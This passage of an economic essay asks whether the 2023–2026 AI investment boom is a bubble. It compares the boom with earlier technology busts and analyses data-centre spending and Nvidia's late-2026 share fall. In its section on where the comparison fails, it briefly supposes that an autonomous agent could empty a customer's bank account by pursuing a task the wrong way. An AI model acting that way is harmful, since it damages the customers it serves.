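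Rapid growth has the same effect, because people who expect to be rich also have less reason to save. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors didn't expect AI to transform or end the world within a few decades, or they were making a very expensive mistake.

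The argument identifies a market price, the long-term real interest rate, that should respond to extinction risk more reliably than share prices do. Its evidence is much stronger for growth than for extinction. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues find that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. Their evidence for extinction comes from how individuals respond to the risk of their own death. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy.

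A high interest rate could mean that investors expect either "doom" or a world of unlimited plenty. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that the two affect asset prices in exactly the same way, because extra money is worthless in both. A low rate is hard to interpret too. People who fear an ordinary disaster save more, because a bond would still pay them when they badly needed money, and their saving lowers rates. In a model by Wachter and Wachter, AI brings expected growth of about 7% a year with a great deal of risk, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4% in 2021, so other influences on rates can easily hide an extinction risk of one or two percent a year.

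Andrews and Farboodi tested how investors respond to AI news by looking at US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters expected human-level AI sooner.

By the simple formula, rates should have risen, but they fell. If the formula is right, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Changes in that chance can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary bonds also rose in price relative to inflation-linked bonds that pay out on the same date. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other possibilities, such as wealthy people saving their gains from AI in safe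 bonds, or AI making government debt safer by improving public finances. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, so the fall in rates doesn't show that investors now think extinction is less likely.

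## What past technology booms show

Earlier technology booms are a better guide to how the AI boom will end than bond prices, which are little help. We now know what investors in those booms paid, what they lost and what they left behind. Investors lost heavily on British railways in the 1840s, American electricity and radio in the 1920s, AI companies in the 1980s and the internet around 2000, but a depression followed only the 1920s boom.

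### British railways in the 1840s

By 1843 Britain had 2,044 miles of railway connecting most of its large cities, and many people thought the network was nearly complete. Investors then set out to make it about ten times as long in roughly six years, as Odlyzko shows in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. In 1847 they put £44 million into railways, which was 7.3% of Britain's economic output and nearly as much as the government's budget. Many people bought part-paid shares, which Quinn and Turner describe in *Democratising Speculation* (2020) as a form of borrowing. A buyer might pay £5 for a £50 share and owe the company the other £45. A 10% rise in the share's full value would then double the buyer's £5, while a 10% fall would wipe it out, and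 the company could still demand the £45.

Railway shares more than doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845. Odlyzko's index fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, originally priced at £50, had reached £120 and had since fallen to £20.

Spending on construction peaked two years after share prices. Companies that had already spent heavily preferred to finish a line and earn a little than to abandon it and earn nothing. Odlyzko's figures show the result:

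| Year | Miles in service | Investment that year | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | £4.8 million | £2,202 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | £13.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £43.9 million | £2,129 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £13.1 million | £1,918 |
| 1856 | 8,707 | £9.0 million | £2,527 |

Official projections put profit at about 7% of capital a year. But construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. For example, a line expected to cost £100 and earn £7 a year needed £11.67 in annual revenue. With 35% less revenue and the higher running costs, it earned £3.79 on an actual cost of £150, a return of 2.5%. The national totals for 1850 show a similar return: counting half of that year's £12.7 million in revenue as profit gives 2.6% on the £245.8 million invested.

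Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen this by mid-1846, because there was no prospect of enough traffic for a network as large as the one they were funding. The science writer Dionysius Lardner published the essential point that October, but construction continued. The Economic History Society's *Speculative Bubbles in History* is less critical of them, citing Gareth Campbell's finding that share prices generally fitted the valuation methods of the time, which assumed that high early dividends would last. Both accounts could be right, because each share could look reasonably priced given its current dividend even though all the lines together could never earn what their owners expected.

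The wider economy suffered less than the shareholders. There was a severe financial panic in late 1847, which many people blamed partly on the railways' demand for money. It ended after the government let the Bank of England issue more banknotes than the law allowed. Between 1847 and 1850, output fell by 12% in money terms, but consumer prices fell by 28% after bad harvests had pushed them up, so people were probably not producing less. Odlyzko takes seriously the argument that railway spending kept Britain out of the depression that hit continental Europe in 1846 and 1847.

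By 1852 Britain had 7,336 miles of railway, in a useful but badly planned network. William Quinn told the economist Tim Harford that paying for it through a bubble had caused problems "right up to the present day" (*Are bubbles good, actually?*, 2025).

### Electricity and radio in the 1920s

In the 1920s, electric power spread rapidly through American factories and homes, and radio brought live music into the living room. People clearly wanted radio, but it was uncertain whether the profits would come from selling sets, making transmitters or broadcasting. Some department stores ran stations at a loss to attract shoppers, as Goldfarb and Kirsch describe in *Bubbles and Crashes*.

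Middle-class savers bought many of the shares, often with borrowed money. In *The Roaring Twenties and the Wall Street Crash* (2020), Quinn and Turner find that loans for buying shares grew rapidly, although money in general was not excessively easy to come by. The Dow Jones index of leading shares rose by 127% from the start of 1927 to October 1929, then fell by 48% in five weeks. Someone who had bought $2,000 of shares at the peak, half on credit, would then have had shares worth $1,040 and a debt of $1,000.

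Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that, even counting dividends, the shares did not recover until the 1960s, when RCA was making most of its money from television.

The Great Depression followed. By 1933 American output had fallen by about a quarter, and roughly one worker in four had no job. Economic historians still disagree about how much the crash contributed. The big New York banks survived the crash with help from the Federal Reserve, and took over many of the loans that other lenders were calling in. Thousands of smaller banks failed in the panics that began in late 1930, but loans against radio and electricity shares were not the main reason.

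The equipment stayed in use. Samuel Insull's utility empire, built from layers of indebted holding companies, collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors, but his customers kept their electricity. Radio kept spreading through the Depression, from about 40% of American households in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940.

### The internet and its cables around 2000

In the late 1990s millions of people began to shop, read and write to each other online, and telecom companies laid optical fibre to carry the traffic. Shareholders paid for most of the websites. Many of these shareholders were new to investing, and some professional investors were also inexperienced. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s, while recent entrants made 40% in 2000.

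Telecom companies borrowed much more. Long-distance fibre in the United States cost on the order of $100 billion, by Odlyzko's figures, and European companies spent about €100 billion on licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks.

The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, rose fivefold between August 1995 and March 2000, and trebled in the last 18 months of that period (Quinn and Turner, 2020, *The Dot-Com Bubble*). By September 2002 it had fallen 77%, and adjusted for inflation, it didn't recover until 2018. The online toy shop eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999, an amount the toy chain Toys "R" Us could take in a single day. In February 2000, eToys was worth $7.7 billion, about a third more than Toys "R" Us. It closed in March 2001.

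The owners of the cables had expected far more traffic than they got. People in the industry often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. At the claimed rate, traffic would have grown almost 2,000-fold in three years instead of about eightfold. The telecom company WorldCom, whose managers had helped spread the claim, went bankrupt in 2002 with debts of about $41 billion.

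The United States had a short, mild recession in 2001. Quinn and Turner think the damage was modest enough that the boom may have been useful overall. But they also think the mild outcome might have made investors and authorities complacent about the housing boom that followed. Much of the fibre lay unused for years before online video and other services needed it. Amazon survived, although its shares lost more than 90% of their value.

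### The AI companies of the 1980s

In the 1980s, AI companies sold expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. One of the best known, XCON, worked out which parts belonged in each order at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

Large companies bought the systems, venture capitalists funded the start-ups, and governments paid for research. Japan began a ten-year "Fifth Generation" computer project in 1982, and the US Defense Department responded with a programme that cost about $1 billion over a decade. The industry's annual sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to more than a billion by 1988.

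Only a few specialised AI companies had publicly traded shares, so the bust is easier to see in AI companies' sales than on the stock market. Several of these specialised companies made Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs. Around 1987 the market for them collapsed because cheaper, general-purpose computers could run the same programs. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics, the market leader, followed in 1993. By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought, according to the journalist Harvey Newquist.

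The software had disappointed customers too. Experts' rules were expensive to keep up to date, and a system could make absurd mistakes in cases its authors hadn't foreseen.

The collapse hardly affected the economy as a whole, but it hurt AI researchers. Governments cut their funding, and some researchers stopped calling their work AI. Such periods are usually called "AI winters" (*When it all comes crashing down*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). The Lisp machines became obsolete, but rule-based programs survived inside ordinary business software, such as systems that help banks decide whether to grant credit.

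### How often new technologies boom and bust

Four famous episodes can't show how common such booms are. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) used statistical tests on the shares of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and found bubbles in 73% of cases. It defined a bubble as a rapid rise and later fall in share prices, whether or not the price had exceeded fundamental value.

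The bubbles were larger when an innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when other products could build on it, as apps build on smartphones. Companies usually sold new shares during the boom. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) presents this as an advantage for innovators because they could raise money on better terms.

The innovating companies' shares also beat the market between the start and the end of the bubble, which benefits people who buy early. If a share rises from $100 to $400 and then falls to $150, someone who bought at the start has gained 50%, while someone who bought at the top has lost 63%.

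The 73% from Sorescu and colleagues is the share of innovations now known to be important that had a boom and bust, not the chance that a boom will end in a bust. An investor in the middle of a boom knows that prices have risen, but not whether the innovation will prove important. Wang and Chen cite evidence that steep rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely but don't necessarily lead to low returns on average. Selling after every steep rise would therefore avoid some crashes but miss some large gains.

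Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 to learn why some technologies produce bubbles and others don't, then tested their explanation on 30 more recent ones. They argue that a bubble is more likely when nobody knows how companies will make money from a technology, when investors can buy shares in firms that depend on it, when a compelling story persuades many people at once, and when inexperienced investors can easily join in. The laser and polyester had no boom and bust. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no plausible story that could have excited investors about either, and no event comparable to Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic, after which 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public.

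Electric lighting set off an investment boom in London in the early 1880s but no comparable boom in Cleveland, Ohio, although companies in both cities used the same system. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with arc lamps in 1879. Wealthy local business people funded his company and mostly held on to their shares. In London, investors could easily buy shares in companies using Brush's system, and they had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of 1882. That May, the Anglo-American Brush company lost £600,000 of its value in three days.

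The comparison is persuasive on access to the market. The importance of beginners is harder to judge, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and fall a bubble only if many beginners were buying and a clear story was circulating. Those are also two of their four causes of bubbles, so some of the connection follows from the definition. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as the telephone. Around 1879, shares in Bell's company went from $50 to $600 within a year after its most powerful rival agreed to stay out of the business, and Goldfarb and Kirsch can't tell whether buyers were foolish or were responding sensibly to good news.

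### Why some busts do more damage

A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but a fall in the value of bank loans can also stop other people from borrowing. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of its owners' money. If it loses $4 billion on loans to data centres, its owners have $4 billion left. To bring the owners' money back to 8% of loans without raising more, the bank must shrink its loans to $50 billion. Shops and house buyers with no connection to data centres then find it harder to borrow. If the bank loses more than $8 billion, it can't repay all its depositors, and its failure may bring down other banks.

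Quinn and Turner argue in *The Bubble Triangle* that the damage a bubble does depends on its size and on how closely the asset is tied to the rest of the economy, most often through banks. They cite estimates that banking crises since 1970 have cost between 15% and 25% of a year's output. Northern Ireland's housing bubble is an example that involved no new technology. Banks financed a boom in which house prices more than trebled between 2002 and 2007, then fell by more than half.

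The railways of the 1840s fit the argument fairly well. Most of the money came from shareholders, and Odlyzko finds that lenders to the railways did very well in almost all cases. In the 1860s Britons invested about as much in railways as in the 1840s, according to Odlyzko, though the economy had grown. This time railway companies and their contractors relied more on credit from financial firms. Overend, Gurney, a London finance house that had made many bad loans, collapsed in May 1866. Panic followed, and the Bank of England kept its interest rate at 10% for three months.

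The difference also depends on who holds the debt. The telecom companies of 2000 had borrowed enormous sums, but bondholders such as pension funds and insurers took many of the losses. A pension fund that loses money on a bond has no depositors who can rush to withdraw their money. This is why it makes sense for the Bank of England to be interested in who lends to AI companies.

The damage from a bust also depends on central banks. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates quickly in 2001, whereas in the early 1930s it let thousands of banks fail. With so few cases, nobody can say precisely how much of the damage in each came from bank lending and how much from policy. Even so, when banks have stayed solvent, technology busts have usually done serious harm only to the people who invested in them.

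### Whether the losses paid for something useful

The best argument for bubbles is that they can fund innovations that benefit society but lose money for investors. Harford cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to consumers. At that rate, a network that costs $10 billion and brings society $100 billion would earn its builders $3.7 billion. Sensible investors would refuse to pay for it, but overexcited ones might. The economist Morck suggests that countries whose customs and institutions encourage manias may therefore do better than others, even though individual investors lose money in the crashes.

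Nordhaus's figure is an average, which weakens this argument. The first railway between two cities may be worth far more than it costs, but a second one beside it may be worth very little, and overexcited investors pay for both. In the 1830s the *Edinburgh Review* complained that companies were often starting two, three or four rival lines at once.

Haddad, Ho and Loualiche find evidence of similar neglect in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, which draws on more than a million patents. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices barely moved, although their profits suffered. Investors seem to have ignored much of the harm to competitors.

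Britain's three railway booms give mixed support to the idea of a useful bubble. Odlyzko shows in *This time is different* (2010) that the 1830s boom eventually rewarded patient investors. In 1841 it still looked like a failure, because costs had overrun by half and a railway newspaper thought almost any other investment would have paid better. Quinn and Turner judge the 1840s boom "much too wasteful to be considered useful". Odlyzko told Harford that the 1860s boom was a disaster for investors and that even its benefit to society is debatable. Later booms probably brought smaller gains because the earlier ones had already connected the busiest places.

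The useful railway lines might also have been funded without a bubble. Governments on the European continent, for example, planned much of their railway building.

Some booms left little behind. European phone companies spent €100 billion on licences to use radio frequencies and still had to build the 3G networks. A bust can also delay a technology. Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that the lighting bubble of 1882 led to a restrictive law, which the gas companies supported, and that London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York had electric light. The fibre boom better supports the idea that bubbles can be useful, because new companies bought the cables cheaply and could use them for decades.

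### Where the comparison with AI fails

Wang and Chen call the analogy between AI and earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous". One danger is that people remember the technologies that lasted. Because railways, electricity and the internet became essential, people usually say that investors in booms lose money while everyone else gains. Harford notes that promoters in the 1830s also tried to sell trains powered by sails and rockets. Investors in those trains lost their money without benefiting anyone else.

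Another difference is the short life of AI chips. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that a glut of "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" would help newcomers, because the established companies could still afford the latest ones. In this respect, AI chips are more like Lisp machines than railway lines. Long-distance transmission lines could serve other customers, but much of the local electrical equipment built for data centres might have no other use. Trained AI models would also survive, and people could keep copying the publicly downloadable ones, although newer models might soon replace them.

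Another difference, Odlyzko told Harford, is that people in the railway age at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

None of these earlier technologies could choose its own actions. An autonomous agent can, and it could empty a customer's bank account by pursuing a task in the wrong way. The four busts came from overpricing, overbuilding and obsolete products, so they provide almost no evidence about how often agents might destroy value themselves. The cheap assets left after an AI bust could also have a different effect. When newcomers bought unused fibre after 2001, the main result was cheaper communication. If an AI bust made computing power cheap, more people could afford to run agents, including people who could never pay for the damage those agents might do.

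## Whether the AI boom of 2023 to 2026 is a bubble

Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, 84% more than a year earlier. Whether investors have overpaid for the AI boom depends mostly on what this spending will earn. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the four companies' forecasts of their capital expenditure for 2026:

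| | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves roughly $205–225 billion for the last quarter. Spending may therefore level off after growing by 22% in one quarter. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered data centre capacity late, so a levelling off need not mean that demand is weaker.

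They have also signed contracts for later years. A machine-written summary on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), puts the commitments of these four companies and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for over $1 trillion of that, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier.

At a discount rate of 10%, $730 billion of spending has to earn about $193 billion a year after running costs to pay for itself if the equipment lasts five years, or $294 billion a year if it lasts only three. If companies spent that much every year for five years, they would need to earn almost $1 trillion a year by the fifth year. The true figures are lower, because buildings last longer than chips and some of Amazon's spending goes into warehouses.

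Borrowing pays for a growing share of this spending. The Bank of England estimates AI-related bonds for 2026 at more than $305 billion. That equals about two-fifths of the four companies' planned spending, though the Bank may have counted a slightly different group of companies.

### What Nvidia's profits show

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a net profit of $65.3 billion for the three months to 25 October, both more than double the figures a year earlier. These results are good evidence that the boom continued into the autumn, but weak evidence that Nvidia's customers will profit from their spending. If Google pays $30,000 for a chip, Nvidia records the sale at once, but Google may need years to find out whether the chip was worth buying.

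Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, 12% more than in the last one. However, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the current quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. Nvidia also expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips) to fall from 75% to 71–72%, so its operating profit per week would hardly change.

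Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth to about 75% for the financial year that begins in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That would bring its revenue to roughly $740 billion, about as much as the four big companies will spend on everything in 2026. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which all AI-related capital spending grows by 16% a year, from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. If that spending rose by 75% in 2027 to match Nvidia's forecast, it could grow by only about 5% a year afterwards without exceeding Goldman's figure for 2031.

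Nvidia's customers are changing too. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data centre products last quarter. Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and their share of these sales rose from about 31% to 44%. Some of these customers have far less money of their own than Google or Microsoft, so Nvidia's growth depends more than before on whether they can borrow.

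Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers also rose, from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The new total is nearly twice what it would cost Nvidia to make everything it hopes to sell in its next financial year. If orders fell sharply, Nvidia could be left with chips it couldn't sell.

AI model developers have to earn money from their users. Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row by the autumn. OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets for the last quarter of the year, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

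### How suppliers and customers finance each other

Nvidia owns shares in some of its customers, including Anthropic, and lends money to AI companies that buy its chips, as NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) explains. Nvidia is also a major investor in CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres.

Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends all the money on Nvidia chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back, reports $10 billion of revenue and still owns the shares. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost $2.5 billion for shares it values at $10 billion. If the developer succeeds, this is a good deal for both companies.

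If investors treat the sale as ordinary business that will recur every year, and value Nvidia at 20 times yearly profit, the $7.5 billion gain would add $150 billion to its market value, ignoring tax. A higher share price makes it easier for Nvidia to invest in more customers. If the developer then fails, Nvidia loses a buyer, has to write off its shares in the developer and may lose the added $150 billion in market value. The developer's lenders and data centre landlords would lose money at the same time.

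Investors would need to know how much of Nvidia's revenue arises in this way, and they can't learn that from the total. When a company like Google pays Nvidia with advertising income, the money comes from outside the circle.

### Who keeps the income

Even if customers pay a great deal for AI, the companies that develop the models may not keep the money. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer for each use. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that Amazon unveiled one, called Ergo, at the start of December. How much a developer can earn from a proprietary model therefore depends on how long that model stays ahead of the free ones.

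Suppose a developer spends $5 billion training a model and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a free model catches up. It makes a profit of $1 billion if its lead lasts six months, but loses $2 billion if the lead lasts only three, even though its customers were very satisfied with the model. It then has to train another model to get ahead again.

Benchmarks may understate how long customers will keep paying for a model. If a company's agent makes 10,000 payments a month and each error costs $500, a model that makes one error per 1,000 payments is worth $5,000 a month more than a model that makes two. The company may also have built its systems around one model and not want to rebuild them every few months. But a developer can charge for these advantages only while they last.

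The owners of data centres are in a better position than developers, because free models also have to run on somebody's chips. This helps explain why Amazon, which rents out computing power, would give a model away. Cheap models could therefore ruin a developer while the data centre owner it rents from prospers, provided that the owner's other customers use enough AI to take up the capacity.

### Dating a bubble from prices

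Statisticians can look for bubbles without estimating anyone's future income. A simplified version of the usual test describes a share's price on day t as

x_t = δx_{t−1} + chance.

If δ is 1, the price has no tendency to rise or fall. If δ is above 1, the price tends to rise by a larger amount each day, because each rise builds on the previous ones. Economists call such a price explosive. The test estimates δ from the first part of the data, then re-estimates it as each day is added. It dates the start of a bubble to the day the estimate rises above an upper threshold.

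Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, point out that older versions of the test assume constant price volatility. The volatility of AI shares changes over time, so a few volatile months can look like a bubble. The older method finds bubbles in 11 of 12 large technology companies between 2022 and 2026. After allowing for changes in volatility, Sarkar and Wells find them in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron.

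They find that bubbles began in the advanced chip manufacturer TSMC in September 2025 and in Alphabet and the memory chip maker Micron in October 2025. All three bubbles were still going when the data ended, months before the fall of autumn 2026. They find no bubble in the Nasdaq index from 2020 to 2026, although the same method detects one from April 1995 to September 2000. If they are right, this boom has been narrower than the dot-com boom.

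The dates are uncertain. With 500 days of data, a bubble starts when the estimate of δ rises above about 1.0012 and ends when it falls below about 1.0062, so an estimate of 1.003 meets both conditions. Sarkar and Wells require the price to stay beyond a threshold for a month or two, which removes brief signals but not this overlap. They date Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 in one analysis and from January to August 2024 in another. The 95% confidence interval for δ lies entirely above 1 only for Micron.

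Their method also can identify only one bubble per company. It identified one for Nvidia in 2024, so it can't show whether the record price of October 2026 reflected another.

A deeper problem is that an explosive price may be correct. Nvidia's profit doubled in a year, and a fair price for a company whose profits explode will explode as well. Wang and Chen therefore want to compare prices with estimates of fundamental value, and define "residual exuberance" as

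RE = log P − log F.

For a data centre that sells for $500 million, this measure is 0.28 if its chips last five years (F = $379 million) and 0.70 if they last three (F = $249 million). Changing this one uncertain assumption more than doubles the apparent bubble. Wang and Chen accept that any such test also tests the analyst's model of value, so they would combine it with evidence from price patterns, investor sentiment, sales of new shares and the time needed to recover capital spending.

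A May 2026 review of existing evidence compared the layers of the industry and concluded that the danger was greatest for highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects. It considered the valuations of the largest listed suppliers much better supported, because those companies already earned large profits. But those profits come partly from the other layers, which weakens the distinction. If speculative data centre projects lose their funding, Nvidia loses some of the sales that made its share price look reasonable.

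### The fall from October to December 2026

Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that by 20 November they had fallen 47.5%, while the Nasdaq had fallen 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value. NPR called the Nasdaq's 10% drop in the final week its worst since March 2020.

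Investors had hoped that Anthropic's stock market debut would restore confidence. The company sold shares at $83 on 19 November, in the largest listing ever. The shares reached $115.10 soon after trading began and ended the first day up 17%, but closed the next day at $88.91, 23% below their peak.

On 23 November Nvidia's shares jumped 30% because Jensen Huang, its founder, returned as chief executive after resigning 11 days earlier. A 30% rise after a 47.5% fall still leaves a share 32% below its record. On 24 November both companies' shares dropped again (CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026)), and Anthropic's fell below their listing price. Since then prices have moved in both directions:

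| Trading day | Main news | Nvidia | Nasdaq | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Report of an accounting inquiry at Nvidia | −14% | −5.3% | −3.7% |
| 25 November | AI suppliers and cloud companies fall further | −3.8% | −0.6% | −0.25% |
| 1 December | AI shares recover | +2.7% | +1.3% | +0.8% |
| 2 December | Investors move money into health care | −3% | −0.5% | −0.04% |
| 4 December | Nvidia delays a report; OpenAI misses targets | −7.8% | −2.4% | −1.5% |

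On 4 December the S&P 500 closed at 7,297 and the Nasdaq at 24,187, according to preliminary figures in The Straits Times. Oracle, now an important builder of AI data centres, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Nvidia closed almost 45% below its record, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), so it had lost most of what it gained on Huang's return.

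Nvidia's shares had become cheap relative to its profit, a common measure of value. They dropped as low as $125 in November, according to *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026). Nvidia had just earned $2.70 a share in one quarter, or $10.80 a year at that rate, so investors were paying less than 12 times its annual profit. At the October record, which must have been at least $238, they were paying at least 22 times that profit.

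If Nvidia paid out all its profit and investors wanted a return of 10%, a price of $125 would make sense for a company whose profit grew by about 1.4% a year forever. But Nvidia was forecasting revenue growth of 75% for the next year alone, so investors evidently doubted that its profits would last. The question is therefore whether Nvidia's profits, rather than its share price, are inflated. They may be high only because its customers are spending too much.

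### Why prices fell

Doubts about AI spending were growing before the scandal at Nvidia. Deutscher cites a Reuters report that the selloff began in August, although Nvidia's share price kept rising until October. The news of 4 December was a concrete reason for these doubts, because OpenAI's revenue has to cover part of the cost of the data centres.

Credit had also tightened. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September, for the first time in over three years. By 2 December the US government was paying 5.08% to borrow for ten years, and traders were almost certain of another rise the following week (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026)). Higher rates reduce what investors will pay for income far in the future, and a company that needs new loans to finish building is in trouble if nobody will lend. But higher rates alone would not bankrupt a sound data centre.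 If the owner who borrowed $300 million over five years paid 11% instead of 8%, the yearly repayments would rise from $75 million to $81 million, still well below an income of $100 million.

On 20 November Reuters reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) reported that on 4 December Nvidia said it could not file its quarterly report on time and that investors should no longer rely on its earlier assurances about its financial controls. Nvidia also said the weaknesses in those controls had not led to any misstatement in its accounts.

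Nvidia regained about a third of its loss in one day on the news that Huang would return to run the company, which suggests that the scandal mattered a good deal. But the gain didn't last, and the scandal can't easily explain why Oracle's shares fell so far.

The effect of export controls is harder to assess. Nvidia's forecast already assumes no sales of data centre computing to China, so stricter rules on direct exports would not lower it. But Huang has acknowledged that people have smuggled Nvidia's chips to China, and the company is re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan (ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026)). If some of its current revenue comes from buyers who pass chips on illegally, enforcement would reduce its sales.

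In the November elections, voters overwhelmingly backed temporary bans on new data centres, Bomey reports. Such bans would hurt companies that sell chips or plan to build data centres, but should help those that already own them, because with less competition they could charge higher rents. On 4 December, shares in CoreWeave and other data centre companies fell along with those of chip makers, so fear of the bans was probably not the main cause of the fall.

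### How the theories fare

In Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, share prices fall shortly before the whole economy adopts a technology, while expected profits are still rising. In March 2026 Gutierrez and Ready looked for this pattern in AI shares and didn't find it. Adoption already seemed likely, yet prices and profitability were rising together. By November the pattern had appeared, at least at Nvidia, which had doubled its profit and raised its forecast while its shares lost almost half their value.

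This is much weaker confirmation than it seems. In the model, the share price falls because AI poses a growing risk to the whole economy, but the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates for other reasons and Nvidia was losing its chief executive. Either could lower the share price while profits rose. Nvidia is also a poor test of the model because its profits measure how much others are investing in AI rather than how productive AI is.

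Other evidence counts against the model. The model predicts that near adoption, good news about AI should lower share prices and bad news should raise them. The report about OpenAI's revenue was bad news, but AI shares fell. The model also predicts falling share prices in the rest of the economy. They fell on 20 November, but on 2 December the Dow Jones index extended its longest winning streak since May 2025 while technology shares declined. A few days of price movements can't refute a theory about years, but these movements fit better with investors losing faith in AI companies than with investors fearing a riskier economy.

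Uncertainty about growth is a simpler explanation, and it doesn't require investors to have been foolish in October. Shares that depend on a small chance of enormous success should fall heavily when that chance shrinks or interest rates rise, and both seem to have happened.

The theory that investors buy shares to resell them can also explain part of the fall. It predicts lower prices when more shares come onto the market, and Anthropic's listing raised more than $93 billion from investors, some of whom may have sold other AI shares to take part. The quick rise and fall in Anthropic's share price also looks speculative. But Nvidia's share price was only about 22 times its profit per share at the October peak, which would be a bubble only if that profit was temporary.

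An overbuilding bust had not yet happened by early December. Microsoft was waiting for capacity, and Micron had already sold 75% of what it could make in 2027. Deutscher reports that another chip company's customers were cancelling orders because memory had become so expensive. These signs of scarcity offer limited reassurance, since data centres stay full until growth stops, and in Zeira's theory confidence is highest just before growth stops.

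The change between October and December was therefore a repricing, and a severe one for Nvidia. Hank Smith of the investment firm Haverford Trust told NPR that AI differs from the dot-com boom because companies such as Meta and Apple are unlikely to go out of business. That is a good reason to expect the largest companies to survive, but it is little help in judging whether CoreWeave will survive or whether shareholders in the surviving companies will get their money back.

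### Figures that would decide the question

| Question | Figures that would help to answer it | Result that would point to a bubble or overbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Are there too many data centres? | Rents for AI chips and the share of chips standing idle | Rents fall faster than chips age, and more chips stand idle |
| Is demand for AI real? | Payments from users outside the AI industry, minus running costs | Most revenue depends on money from suppliers and investors |
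| Has AI's risk become systematic? | How closely AI shares follow the market on days without news about Nvidia | No closer than before, which would count against the 2009 model |
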